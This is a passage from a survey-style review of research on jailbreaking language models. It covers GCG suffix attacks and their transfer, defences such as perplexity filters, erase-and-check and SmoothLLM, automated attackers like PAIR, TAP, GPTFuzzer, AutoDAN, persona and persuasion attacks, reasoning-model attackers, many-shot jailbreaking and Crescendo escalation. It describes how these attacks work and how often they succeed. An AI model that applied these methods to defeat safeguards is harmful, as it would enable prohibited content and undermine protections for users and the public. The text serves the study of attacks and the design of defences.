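| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 14.4% | 38.4% | 1.3% |
| Every suffix tried in turn | 86.6% | 46.9% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 2.1% |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's text gives slightly different figures, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4 in one place and "up to 84%" for the two models in another.

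The last row, which people usually quote, counts a request as a success if any suffix worked. This is fair for a persistent attacker but overstates what a single suffix could do. The test was also more lenient for PaLM 2, because the researchers sampled eight replies to each prompt and needed only one to comply. Joining the suffixes raised the success rate a lot on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the long input and replied with a request for clarification.

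Some of the computed strings were partly readable. One included an instruction to restate the first sentence with a word of agreement, so the search had more or less reproduced prefix injection. One of the researchers also improved the results by hand, spending up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and got nearly all of them to work.

The suffixes worked much more often on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2. To explain the difference, Zou and colleagues pointed to Vicuna's training data, which included ChatGPT's replies. Research on image classifiers had found that attacks transfer much better between a model and a copy trained on its outputs than between unrelated models. On this view, optimising a suffix against Vicuna also partly optimised it against ChatGPT.

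Zou and colleagues proposed testing this explanation by training similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and building suffixes on those copies. They reported that a suffix built on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs had the highest average success rate across a group of black-box models. The explanation predicts that the suffix would work better on Claude in particular, but an average over the group doesn't show whether it did. Vicuna's training data also doesn't explain the results for Google's PaLM 2, though Zou and colleagues suggested that models trained on similar text might share some weaknesses anyway.

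Claude's low figures may also partly reflect a separate filter. Anthropic's chat website, unlike its programming interface, seemed to block some prompts before they reached the model. The researchers got one harmful answer from Claude 2 with a word game that replaced the sensitive terms, followed by a suffix.

As optimisation continued, the suffixes worked on more black-box models at first, but then on fewer, even though the loss on the source models was still falling slowly. The suffixes had apparently begun to overfit to quirks of the source models.

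### Defences aimed at the suffix

GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish, and changing a few characters often breaks them. Within about ten weeks of GCG's publication, three research groups had released defences that exploited these weaknesses or deleted the suffix.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, adapted several standard ideas from image research. Their most effective was a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and for a prompt $X$ of $|X|$ tokens its logarithm is

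$$\log \text{ppl}(X) = -\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}).$$

The filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold, which Jain and colleagues set just high enough to let through every plain request in AdvBench. It caught nearly every GCG suffix, but it also rejected about 6% of ordinary instructions on average, or 9% in a stricter version that checked prompts in short segments. They considered this too many for a filter that blocks prompts outright, and suggested using it to select prompts for closer inspection.

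An attacker who knows about the filter can try to satisfy it, by minimising

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}},$$

where the first loss is GCG's and the second penalises high perplexity. As the weight $\alpha$ increased, the suffixes became more fluent and stopped working. Shorter suffixes coped better, succeeding 52% of the time in one setting, but the stricter filter still caught about two thirds of them.

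Jain and colleagues also tried three other defences:

- **Paraphrasing.** ChatGPT rewrote each prompt before the target model saw it, which usually removed the suffix. Success on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as with no attack. The cost was a drop of 10% to 15% in the quality of ordinary answers. The researchers also showed that an attacker with the paraphrasing model's weights could compute a prompt that made it reproduce a suffix exactly.
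- **Retokenisation.** The defender splits words into smaller tokens than usual, to disrupt the combinations that the suffix depends on. Success on Vicuna fell only to 52%, and plain harmful requests became slightly more successful, perhaps because safety training had not covered text split in this way.
- **Adversarial training.** A developer can train a model to refuse in response to attacks. Computing fresh suffixes throughout training would have been far too slow, so the researchers used hostile prompts that people had written for Anthropic. This made almost no difference, with GCG still succeeding 95% of the time.

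Zou and colleagues noted that every detector proposed for adversarial images had eventually failed, and they expected detectors for text to fail too. Jain and colleagues thought text might be different, because attacking a chatbot took 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacking an image classifier, and the optimisers of 2023 struggled to satisfy two goals at once. They acknowledged that a better optimiser could change this. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, pointed out that newer attacks could already evade perplexity filters by producing natural-looking text.

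Kumar and colleagues wanted a defence with a guarantee that covered attacks not yet invented. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels text harmful or safe. The filter checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. If it flags any version, the method rejects the prompt.

Suppose an attacker adds a suffix $s$ of at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request $P$. One of the shortened versions is then exactly $P$, so

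$$\Pr[\text{erase-and-check rejects } P+s] \;\geq\; \Pr[\text{the filter flags } P].$$

This bound holds for any suffix the attacker chooses. With Llama 2 as the filter, the method was certain to catch 92% of AdvBench's harmful requests, and it still passed 97% of safe prompts when set to guard against suffixes of up to 20 tokens. A small classifier trained for the task did better on both measures and ran up to 20 times faster.

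The guarantee covers only added tokens, up to a set number $d$, so an attacker can escape it with a longer suffix, or by rewording or translating the request. It also depends on the filter judging the plain request correctly. Covering a suffix takes about $d$ checks, but if the attacker can scatter $d$ tokens anywhere in a prompt of $n$ tokens, the number of checks grows roughly as $n^d$. Allowing for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt, even with the small classifier. Each extra check also adds a chance of flagging a harmless prompt by mistake.

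In October 2023, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, reported that changing a tenth of the characters in a suffix could reduce its success rate to below 1%. Their defence makes several copies of each prompt, alters random characters in each copy, and sends them all to the model. An automatic judge decides which replies comply with a harmful request, and the user gets a reply that agrees with the majority. If each altered copy has probability $a$ of defeating the attack, then with $N$ copies the defence succeeds with probability

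$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}a^{t}(1-a)^{N-t}.$$

For example, if each copy defeats the attack 80% of the time, ten copies together defeat it more than 99% of the time. Robey and colleagues could calculate $a$ only by assuming that a suffix always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. Their guarantee is therefore weaker than that of erase-and-check, which needs no such assumption.

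In tests, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. An attack aimed at a simplified version of the defence did no better. The defence runs the model once for each copy of the prompt, usually no more than 20 times, whereas GCG ran it about 256,000 times to compute one suffix. SmoothLLM also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, Vicuna's accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.9%. A variant that answered the unaltered prompt whenever the vote found no attack showed no such loss on one test of following instructions.

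SmoothLLM was less effective against attacks in ordinary English, which still work with a few typing errors. It only halved the success rate of one such attack on Vicuna and GPT-4. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) judged that such character-level defences had an unfavourable trade-off between safety and usefulness, and proposed changing prompts in ways that keep their meaning.

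### Doubts about transfer

An attacker who has a model's weights doesn't really need a suffix because, as Jain and colleagues noted, further training can remove the model's refusals. Qi and colleagues did this with ten examples. GCG was mainly a threat to chatbots whose weights were private, and that threat depended on suffixes found on other models also working on those chatbots.

*On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* cast doubt as early as October 2023 on whether optimised suffixes were practical for attacks. Computing one suffix took about 12 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and suffixes built on Vicuna were much less effective against other models.

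Meade, Patel and Reddy published the most thorough challenge, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, in April 2024. They rebuilt three suffixes on each of the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco and tested them on open-weight models. The suffixes substantially raised the share of harmful answers on some models, but the average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama 2 chat (7B) and a version of Starling-7B.

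The developers of all three of those models had used preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, as in RLHF. Vicuna and several others had only learned to imitate example answers. Across the 13 models in the study, preference-trained models resisted suffixes much better, even suffixes optimised directly on them. Suffixes for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model didn't work on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa.

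To examine the difference, Meade and colleagues trained a plain Llama 2 model to imitate the replies of the safety-trained version. The imitator gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of direct requests, and the original gave none. But GCG broke the imitator within the first few steps of the search. A model can evidently learn another's refusals without gaining its resistance to attack, which suggests that Vicuna was an unusually easy first target.

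Preference training can't fully explain why some models resist transferred attacks, because GPT-3.5 had it too, and Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer from Vicuna to GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's link to Vicuna through the training data remains the best explanation for that exception. Meade and colleagues saw little transfer to GPT-4, but OpenAI may have blocked the attack by then, since Zou and colleagues had warned the companies before publishing. Meade and colleagues may also have underestimated GCG, because they limited each search to 24 hours and judged only the first 64 tokens of each reply.

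Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked inside the models. For each of four small open-weight models, they computed 10,000 suffixes, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried them on other requests. They then used the refusal direction $r$, the direction in a model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. If $a$ is the activation for a request alone and $a_s$ the activation with suffix $s$ added, the suffix's "push" away from refusal is

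$$\Delta = \langle a, r\rangle - \langle a_s, r\rangle.$$

Suffixes that pushed the model's activations further from the refusal direction were more likely to work on new requests, and requests that activated this direction less without a suffix were easier to attack. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most about 5% of the variation in whether a suffix worked on both. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others. These results support the idea that a universal suffix mainly suppresses refusal in general, largely regardless of the request's subject.

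Suffixes built on Llama 3.2, which was hard to attack, worked better on the more vulnerable Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. A suffix that can overcome a stronger refusal may overcome a weaker one more easily, but Qwen's own vulnerability could explain much of the difference. Ball and colleagues also used their findings to modify attacks and raise their success rates, so the evidence is somewhat stronger than correlation alone.

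GCG's success rate has been hard to establish even on a single known model. According to *Sockpuppetting* (2026), published rates for Llama 2 chat (7B) range from 23.7% to 88%. Part of this spread comes from comparing different experiments. Zou and colleagues reported 88% for one universal suffix, tested on the requests used to build it, and 56% for a separate suffix for each request. Random variation between runs probably accounts for some of the rest.

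### Suffix attacks on the models of 2025 and 2026

Suffixes built on small open-weight models now rarely work on leading commercial ones. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested suffixes built on Qwen3-4B, counting only cases where the attack had succeeded on that model. They worked about 22% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, with universal suffixes working 7.7% of the time. These were prompt injections, so the results don't directly measure how well the models refuse harmful requests.

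Jailbreak tests on slightly older models show a similar pattern. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes an improved optimiser whose universal suffix, developed using Vicuna, worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo 82% of the time. The suffix also did better than GCG on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models, but its success rates there were still low. Developers have probably trained newer models to resist GCG and similar attacks, as *Sockpuppetting* suggests, but they seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to check.

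White-box attacks, by contrast, have become stronger. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents repeatedly wrote, tested and revised optimisation methods, starting from more than 30 designed by people. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that labels messages safe or unsafe. On 40 dangerous requests that the agents had not seen, their best method got up to 80% past the model, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. Another method, which agents developed on three unrelated models, succeeded every time at prompt injection against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist it. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning existing ideas.

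Text optimisers improved a great deal, which answers part of the question that Jain and colleagues left open in 2023. The improvement matters most when an attacker can download a model's weights but can't alter the copy in use, for instance when a company puts a publicly available filter in front of its own chatbot. By October 2023, researchers had already turned to attacks in ordinary language for chatbots with private weights, using one model to write the prompts and another to answer them.

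## Attacks written by language models

In late 2023, researchers returned to DeepMind's 2022 idea of using one language model to test another, this time to attack chatbots with safety training. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) gave an attacker model a specific harmful request and had it rewrite its prompt until the target complied. The attacker wrote ordinary English and needed only black-box access, so it could attack commercial chatbots directly instead of relying on transfer, as GCG did.

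### PAIR

Chao and colleagues called their method Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). It repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model, which has instructions describing the request and a general strategy, writes a prompt.
2. The target model replies.
3. A judge decides whether the reply fulfils the request.
4. If it doesn't, the attacker model reads the prompt, the reply and the verdict, notes what to improve, and writes a new prompt.

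Each prompt starts a new conversation with the target, so PAIR searches for a single effective prompt. Its strategies were role play, logical argument and appeals to authority. Role play alone worked on 82 of the 88 requests for which PAIR jailbroke Vicuna.

The table gives results from the July 2024 revision of the paper. The first test used 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, with the open-weight model Mixtral as the attacker. The second used 50 requests from AdvBench, with Vicuna as the attacker.

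| Target model | JailbreakBench | Queries per success | AdvBench | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (13B) | 88% | 10.0 | 100% | 11.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 72% | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 60% | 15.6 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 62% | 16.6 |
| Llama 2 chat (7B) | 4% | 56.0 | 10% | 33.8 |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 3% | 13.7 | 6% | 28.0 |
| Claude 2 | 0% | – | 6% | 17.7 |

The "twenty queries" in the title of the PAIR paper match the AdvBench results better than the other results. The average query counts also leave out failed requests. In the JailbreakBench test, PAIR stopped after 90 queries on a request, so if each failed request used all 90, PAIR needed about 120 queries for each successful jailbreak of GPT-4.

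PAIR was still far faster and cheaper than GCG. A successful attack on Vicuna took 34 seconds and cost less than three cents, while GCG ran for nearly two hours on a high-end graphics processor. The difference in queries is less clear, because Chao and colleagues reported that GCG used 256,000 queries per request in one table and 5,120 in another. Their claim of a more than 250-fold improvement matches the smaller figure. PAIR also sends its queries to the company that runs the target model, which can count or block them, while GCG runs its queries on the attacker's own copy of a model.

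Chao and colleagues attributed their attack's poor results on Llama 2 and Claude to extensive safety training. But they ran Llama 2 with Meta's default system prompt, which tells the model to be safe, so the prompt may explain part of the Llama 2 result.

Refinement mattered less than the method's name suggests. Most successes came on the first or second attempt, and the researchers got better results from many short searches than from a few long ones. Removing the notes on what to improve lowered the success rate on Vicuna from 93% to 87%. This six-point drop is only slightly larger than the five-point difference between two results, 93% and 88%, that the researchers reported for what seems to be the same set-up.

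### Branching searches and mutated templates

In December 2023, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) extended PAIR in *Tree of Attacks* by having the attacker model write several revisions of each prompt. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), discards revisions that drift from the original request, sends the rest to the target, and keeps the highest-scoring ones for the next round.

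On the same 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge, TAP succeeded against GPT-4 on 90% of requests with an average of 29 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with an average of 40. Against Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded on 60% and PAIR on 24%, but TAP used twice as many queries. Against Llama 2 chat, TAP succeeded on 4% and PAIR on none. Placing Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, between GPT-4 and the user reduced TAP's success rate only to 84%.

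Mehrotra and colleagues also tested the two additions separately on GPT-4 Turbo. Without branching, success fell from 84% to 48%, even though they ran this version 40 times per request and counted the request as a success if any run worked. Without the check for drift, success fell to 72% and the average number of queries more than doubled. Off-topic prompts could then crowd out useful ones when the program chose which to keep.

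A month before PAIR, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) had started from jailbreaks that people had already written. Their method, described in *GPTFUZZER*, borrows from fuzzing, a way of finding bugs by feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs. They took 77 templates from an earlier collection, had ChatGPT rewrite them, inserted harmful questions, and kept any rewritten template that worked. One rule for choosing the next template to rewrite gave each a score of

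$$\bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the template's average success so far, $n$ the number of times the program has chosen it, $N$ the total number of rounds, and $c$ a constant. The first term favours templates that have worked and the second favours those it has rarely tried. Because this rule could get stuck on descendants of one early success, the researchers designed a tree search that preserved more variety.

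The original templates had all failed on 46 of 100 questions put to Llama 2 chat. Starting from the five best, GPTFuzzer got answers to all 46, after 22 queries on average. Starting only from templates that had failed on every question, it still got answers to 21. Safety training had apparently made Llama 2 better at resisting particular wordings than at resisting the tricks behind them.

Yu, Lin and colleagues also reported a 90% success rate on Claude 2 with templates built on other models, which is hard to reconcile with PAIR's 0% to 6%. The two studies used different questions and different judges, which may explain part of the gap.

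### Readable text from optimisation

Other researchers kept GCG's goal of making the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing, but searched for text that would pass a perplexity filter. Two papers from October 2023 described different methods for this, both called AutoDAN.

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a genetic algorithm, a search modelled on natural selection, to improve jailbreak prompts. A language model first writes many variants of a DAN-like prompt. The program scores each variant with GCG's loss, swaps sentences between the better ones, and copies words from high-scoring prompts into others. The language model also rewrites some prompts to add variety. The method needs the target model's output probabilities but not its gradients.

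On Llama 2 chat without Meta's system prompt, the original prompt succeeded on 2% of requests, GCG on 45% and AutoDAN on 61%. A perplexity filter cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 97% to 39% and had no effect on AutoDAN. AutoDAN prompts built on Llama 2 also worked on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 for 66% of requests, compared with 17% for GCG. The researchers acknowledged that AutoDAN's search did badly when Llama 2 had a strong protective system prompt.

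The other *AutoDAN* (2023), by Zhu and colleagues, used gradients to build prompts from scratch. It optimised them only for success and readability, but many resembled prompts that people write. Some set the task in fiction, a foreign language or program code, which fits mismatched generalisation. Others gave detailed orders about format, which looks more like competing objectives. The resemblance is not entirely independent evidence for those explanations, because the method used a language model trained on human writing to measure readability.

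Both methods needed a new search for each attack, unless the attacker reused one prompt for many requests. In *AdvPrompter*, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write a suitable suffix for any request. They combined a loss like GCG's with a penalty for unnatural text, much as Jain and colleagues had done to attack their own perplexity filter. Training alternated between searching for good suffixes and teaching the model to produce them. For a target with 7 billion parameters, training took about 16 hours on two high-end GPUs, after which the model could write a suffix in one or two seconds.

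On new requests to the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, a single suffix worked 33% of the time, and at least one of ten worked 88%. Under a stricter judge, these figures fell to 23% and 73%. On Llama 2 chat, at least one of ten suffixes worked for only 8% of requests, but this rose to 46% when the researchers first trained the attacker on suffixes found for Vicuna.

AdvPrompter's speed also helped defenders. Jain and colleagues had found it far too slow to compute new GCG suffixes during training, but Paulus and colleagues could generate 2,000 attacks with AdvPrompter and train the target model to refuse them. The attack success rate on Vicuna within six attempts fell from 82% to 4%, and the model's score on a test of general knowledge barely changed. When they trained AdvPrompter again on the hardened model, it was about a third as effective as before. These tests used only AdvPrompter's own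 attacks, so they don't show that the model could resist other kinds.

### Personas and persuasion

In November 2023, Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues automated role-play jailbreaks in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*. They used one question for each of 43 kinds of content that developers prohibited. GPT-4 invented characters who would give a harmful answer, then wrote prompts to make the target model play them. With these prompts, the share of replies judged harmful rose from 0.2% to 42% on GPT-4, from 1.4% to 61% on Claude 2, and from 0.2% to 36% on Vicuna.

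Claude 2 did much worse here than against PAIR, but the tests were different. Some of the questions were innocent, such as one about the roles of men and women in society. A model could answer it harmlessly, but gave a sexist answer when it adopted a persona. The attack succeeded most often in producing xenophobia, disinformation and sexism, at over 80% across the three models. Developers wanted to prevent such text, but it is very different from instructions for a crime. The paper's examples of detailed criminal instructions came from a version of the attack that a person adjusted, which took 10 to 30 minutes.

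In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024), Zeng, Lin and colleagues collected 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, marketing and other fields, and trained GPT-3.5 to reword a request using any of them. They first tested 33,600 reworded requests on GPT-3.5. Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority were among the most effective techniques, and threats were among the least effective. The best technique depended on the subject of the request. Logical appeals worked well for getting legal advice but less well for political campaigning, where negative emotional appeals did better.

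The researchers then trained the rewording model on 230 successful attacks. For each of 50 AdvBench requests, they tried all 40 techniques in each of up to ten rounds, for a maximum of 400 prompts per request. At least one prompt succeeded for 92% of requests on Llama 2 chat and GPT-4, and for 94% on GPT-3.5. In a shorter test of three rounds, none worked on Claude 1 or Claude 2.

Zeng and colleagues suggested that more capable models might be easier to persuade, because GPT-4 complied sooner than GPT-3.5. But the two models differed by only one request out of 50 after three rounds, and after ten GPT-3.5 had complied with more. Rewording can also soften a request. In one of their examples about explosives, the reworded request was only for a high-level account of the chemistry, so some successful attacks may have produced less than a full answer to the original request.

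### Comparing the methods

The figures below come from papers that used different models, requests, judges and numbers of attempts, so they cannot be used to rank the attacks. The result for Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN is from tests by Paulus and colleagues, and the GCG results are from Chao and colleagues.

| Method | Access to the target | Cost | Text | Llama 2 chat (7B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
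| GCG | Weights | 256,000 queries per request | Mostly gibberish | 2% | 4%, by transfer |
| PAIR | Black-box | Up to 90 queries per request | Readable | 4% | 48% |
| TAP | Black-box | 29 queries on average (GPT-4) | Readable | 4% | 90% |
| GPTFuzzer | Black-box | 50,000 queries for 100 questions | Readable | 60%, best template | – |
| AutoDAN (Liu, Xu) | Output probabilities | 12 minutes per request | Readable | 61% | – |
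| AutoDAN (Zhu) | Weights | About 20 minutes per request | Readable | 21% | – |
| Persona modulation | Black-box | 45 replies per question | Readable | – | 42% of replies |
| Persuasion | Black-box | Up to 400 prompts per request | Readable | 92% | 92% |
| AdvPrompter | Output probabilities, in training | 16 hours of training, then seconds | Readable | 8% to 46%, ten attempts | – |

Attack success rates mean little outside the experiment that produced them, as PAIR's results on Llama 2 chat show. Chao and colleagues reported 4% and 10% on their two sets of requests, Mehrotra and colleagues got 0%, and Zeng and colleagues got 30%.

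Readable prompts had a clear advantage against filters. In Chao and colleagues' tests, a perplexity filter lowered PAIR's success rate on Vicuna only from 88% to 81%, while GCG's fell from 56% to 3%. The filter worked better on GPT-3.5, where it cut PAIR's success rate from 51% to 17%. Readable prompts also tended to transfer better between models. Prompts that PAIR had found on Vicuna worked 27% of the time on GPT-4, compared with 4% for GCG's, although GCG's did slightly better on GPT-3.5.

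Prompts written by language models were also more useful to developers than GCG suffixes. Developers can learn almost nothing from a GCG suffix about why a model failed, but a developer who reads 80 successful prompts and finds role play in nearly all of them knows to work on role play next.

### Limits of the attacker and the judge

Larger attacker models did not always perform better. With Vicuna as the target, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests using Mixtral, 78% using the much smaller Vicuna, and 69% using GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues thought GPT-3.5 did worse because of its safety training and its trouble keeping to the required format. Zeng and colleagues had trained their own rewording model partly because safety-trained models often refused to do the rewording, and Shah and colleagues had to jailbreak GPT-4 before it would help them. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025)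 describes J2, a later method that uses a jailbroken model to attack other models or another copy of itself.

The attackers also relied on ideas that people supplied. Removing the sample prompts from PAIR's instructions lowered its success rate from 93% to 76% and made its attacks more direct and less inventive. Mehrotra and colleagues left open whether TAP could find jailbreaks significantly different from known ones. This evidence suggests that the methods of 2023 were good at adapting known tricks to new requests, which is enough to defeat a chatbot but may miss weaknesses nobody has thought of.

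A judge's mistakes do more damage in these methods than in a simple test, because the judge also decides when to stop. A false alarm ends the search and counts as a success. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of failed replies, the chance of at least one false success in 90 attempts would be

$$1 - 0.99^{90} \approx 60\%.$$

PAIR's judge clearly did better than that on plain refusals, since it counted none of Claude 2's replies as jailbreaks across 100 requests, with up to 90 attempts at each. It was more likely to make mistakes on replies that went along with a prompt but contained nothing useful.

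### Reasoning models as attackers

By 2025 attacker models needed less help. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can plan an attack in text that the target doesn't receive. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models general instructions and 70 harmful requests, then ran ten-turn conversations between each of them and nine target models. Unlike PAIR's targets, these received the earlier messages in the conversation. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 judged the replies, although Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker and a target, and Grok 3 was also a target. An attack counted as successful only if a reply received the highest harm score.

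The study's best-known figure is a 97% success rate, meaning that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target succeeded. Success rates for individual targets, counting a success by any of the four attackers, varied widely: 90% for DeepSeek-V3, 61% for GPT-4o, 34% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 3% for Claude 4 Sonnet. When the researchers sent the requests directly, no target gave the most harmful kind of answer to more than about 4% of them.

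As attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on at least one target for 90% of requests and Qwen3 235B for 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that it had succeeded and then refused to continue. The attackers used flattery in about 85% of their messages and often claimed an educational purpose, mostly following suggestions in their instructions.

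For the version published in February 2026, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) repeated part of the experiment with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, as the attacker. They concluded that reasoning was essential because only 4 of 900 replies received the highest score. A test of one model on about ten requests can't establish that, and DeepSeek-V3's average harm score of 0.89 was higher than the 0.55 that Qwen3 achieved with reasoning on the full set of requests.

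They warned of "alignment regression", in which each more capable generation of models undermines the safety of earlier ones. Claude 4 Sonnet's results suggest that targets can improve too. As a simple defence, the researchers added a fixed safety reminder to every message the target received, and only 5 of DeepSeek-R1's 900 prompts then drew the most harmful kind of answer. They did not measure whether the reminder made the targets less helpful.

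Attackers may be able to use a small trained model instead of a large reasoning model. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, reports that Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning in 2025 to train attacker models with as few as 1 billion parameters, and that these succeeded against much larger models.

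## Long, multi-turn and repeated attacks in 2024, and the defences they met

Most attacks in 2023 fitted into a single message. In 2024 researchers showed that attackers could also exploit ordinary features of chatbots. Some of these features were new. Models could read far longer inputs than before, and some companies let customers see a model's output probabilities or write the first words of its reply. Other features, such as the ability to hold a long conversation or send the same request again, had always been available. Researchers had mostly tested defences against single messages, and several defences that did well in those tests did much worse against the new attacks.

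### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. At the start of 2023 a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, and within about a year the longest held 10 million. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, posted on 2 April 2024, described an attack that relies on these longer windows. The attacker fills the prompt with an invented conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then adds a real question, and the model continues the pattern by answering it. Before publishing the post, Anthropic warned other developers and added protections to its own systems.

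Many-shot jailbreaking relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without further training. Yuan and colleagues had put three harmful examples into their cipher prompts in 2023. Anil, Durmus and colleagues used hundreds in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, but 256 worked consistently on tasks that ranged from insulting the user to producing violent or deceitful text. On requests about malicious uses, the success rate was still rising at the longest prompt length, nearly 70,000 tokens.

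The researchers also asked Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy. About 128 examples were enough to make all five give the malign answers. This is good evidence that the weakness was widespread, although the answers themselves contained no dangerous information.

The examples did not have to be about the same subject as the real question. When the question was about deception, examples only about discrimination failed, but a mixture from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. An attacker therefore did not need samples of the information they wanted.

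Success rose in a regular way. For $n$ examples, Anil and colleagues found that

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid n \text{ examples})\big] = C n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

This is a power law. $C$ reflects how unlikely the harmful reply is to begin with, $\alpha$ reflects how quickly extra examples make it more likely, and $K$ is a floor below which the left-hand side never falls. For example, if a request has $C = 4$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, the probability of a harmful reply is about 2% after one example, 37% after 16 and 78% after 256.

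Safety training raised $C$ but hardly changed $\alpha$. In the example above, doubling $C$ means the attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability. This is a real obstacle when the context window is short, but only a minor one when the window can hold several novels. Training the model specifically to resist many-shot prompts of up to ten examples had the same limited effect.

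In-context learning on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, also followed power laws, and larger models learned faster from examples. Anil and colleagues therefore thought the weakness might be hard to remove without damaging this useful ability. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) later reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B.

Adding text before and after the prompt to warn the model about jailbreaks cut the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals instead cut it only to 54%. The researchers did not measure how much the warning would harm ordinary use, leaving that for later work.

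### Conversations that escalate

Many-shot prompts usually required access to a model's programming interface, because chat websites did not let users insert an invented history. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), a Microsoft paper also published in April 2024, described an attack called Crescendo that needed only a conversation. The attacker opens with a harmless question on a related subject and asks for a little more at each turn, usually by referring to what the model has just written. Some of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed in 2022 and 2023 were already doing something similar. Input filters have trouble detecting the attack because no single message needs to state the harmful request.

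The researchers first carried out the attack by hand on seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, with at most four attempts at each of ten tasks. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 cases, although a filter on Google's chat service blocked the finished text in two of them. The tasks ranged in seriousness from a drug recipe to a profane rant about inflation.

They then examined why the gradual approach worked, using a mild example in which three requests led Llama 2 (70B) to write a paragraph containing a swear word. To estimate the chance of compliance, they measured the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" rather than "I", the usual start of a refusal. The chance was 99.9% when the final request followed both earlier steps, and 17.3% without the first step. It was below 1% when the final request named the word instead of referring back to the model's own text. This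 is a single example on one model, but it agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding that what a model has already written affects whether it refuses.

For larger tests, Russinovich and colleagues had GPT-4 conduct the conversation for up to ten rounds. If the target refused, the program deleted that exchange and tried a different question. They ran each attack ten times on 50 AdvBench requests. GPT-4 judged the results, and a further GPT-4 check reviewed the judge's reasoning.

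| Attack | GPT-4, average run | GPT-4, at least one run in ten | Gemini Pro, average run | Gemini Pro, at least one run in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98.0% | 82.6% | 100.0% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76.0% | 33.0% | 80.0% |
| Many-shot | 37.0% | 86.0% | 35.4% | 88.0% |
| Contextual interaction (all turns written in advance) | 35.6% | 82.0% | 42.4% | 92.0% |

Crescendo did better than the attack whose turns were all written in advance, which suggests that responding to the model's replies helped. The many-shot figures are probably too low, because the Microsoft team used only 100 harmful examples and took them from another dataset, as Anil and colleagues had generated theirs with a private model.

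### Attacks fitted to each model

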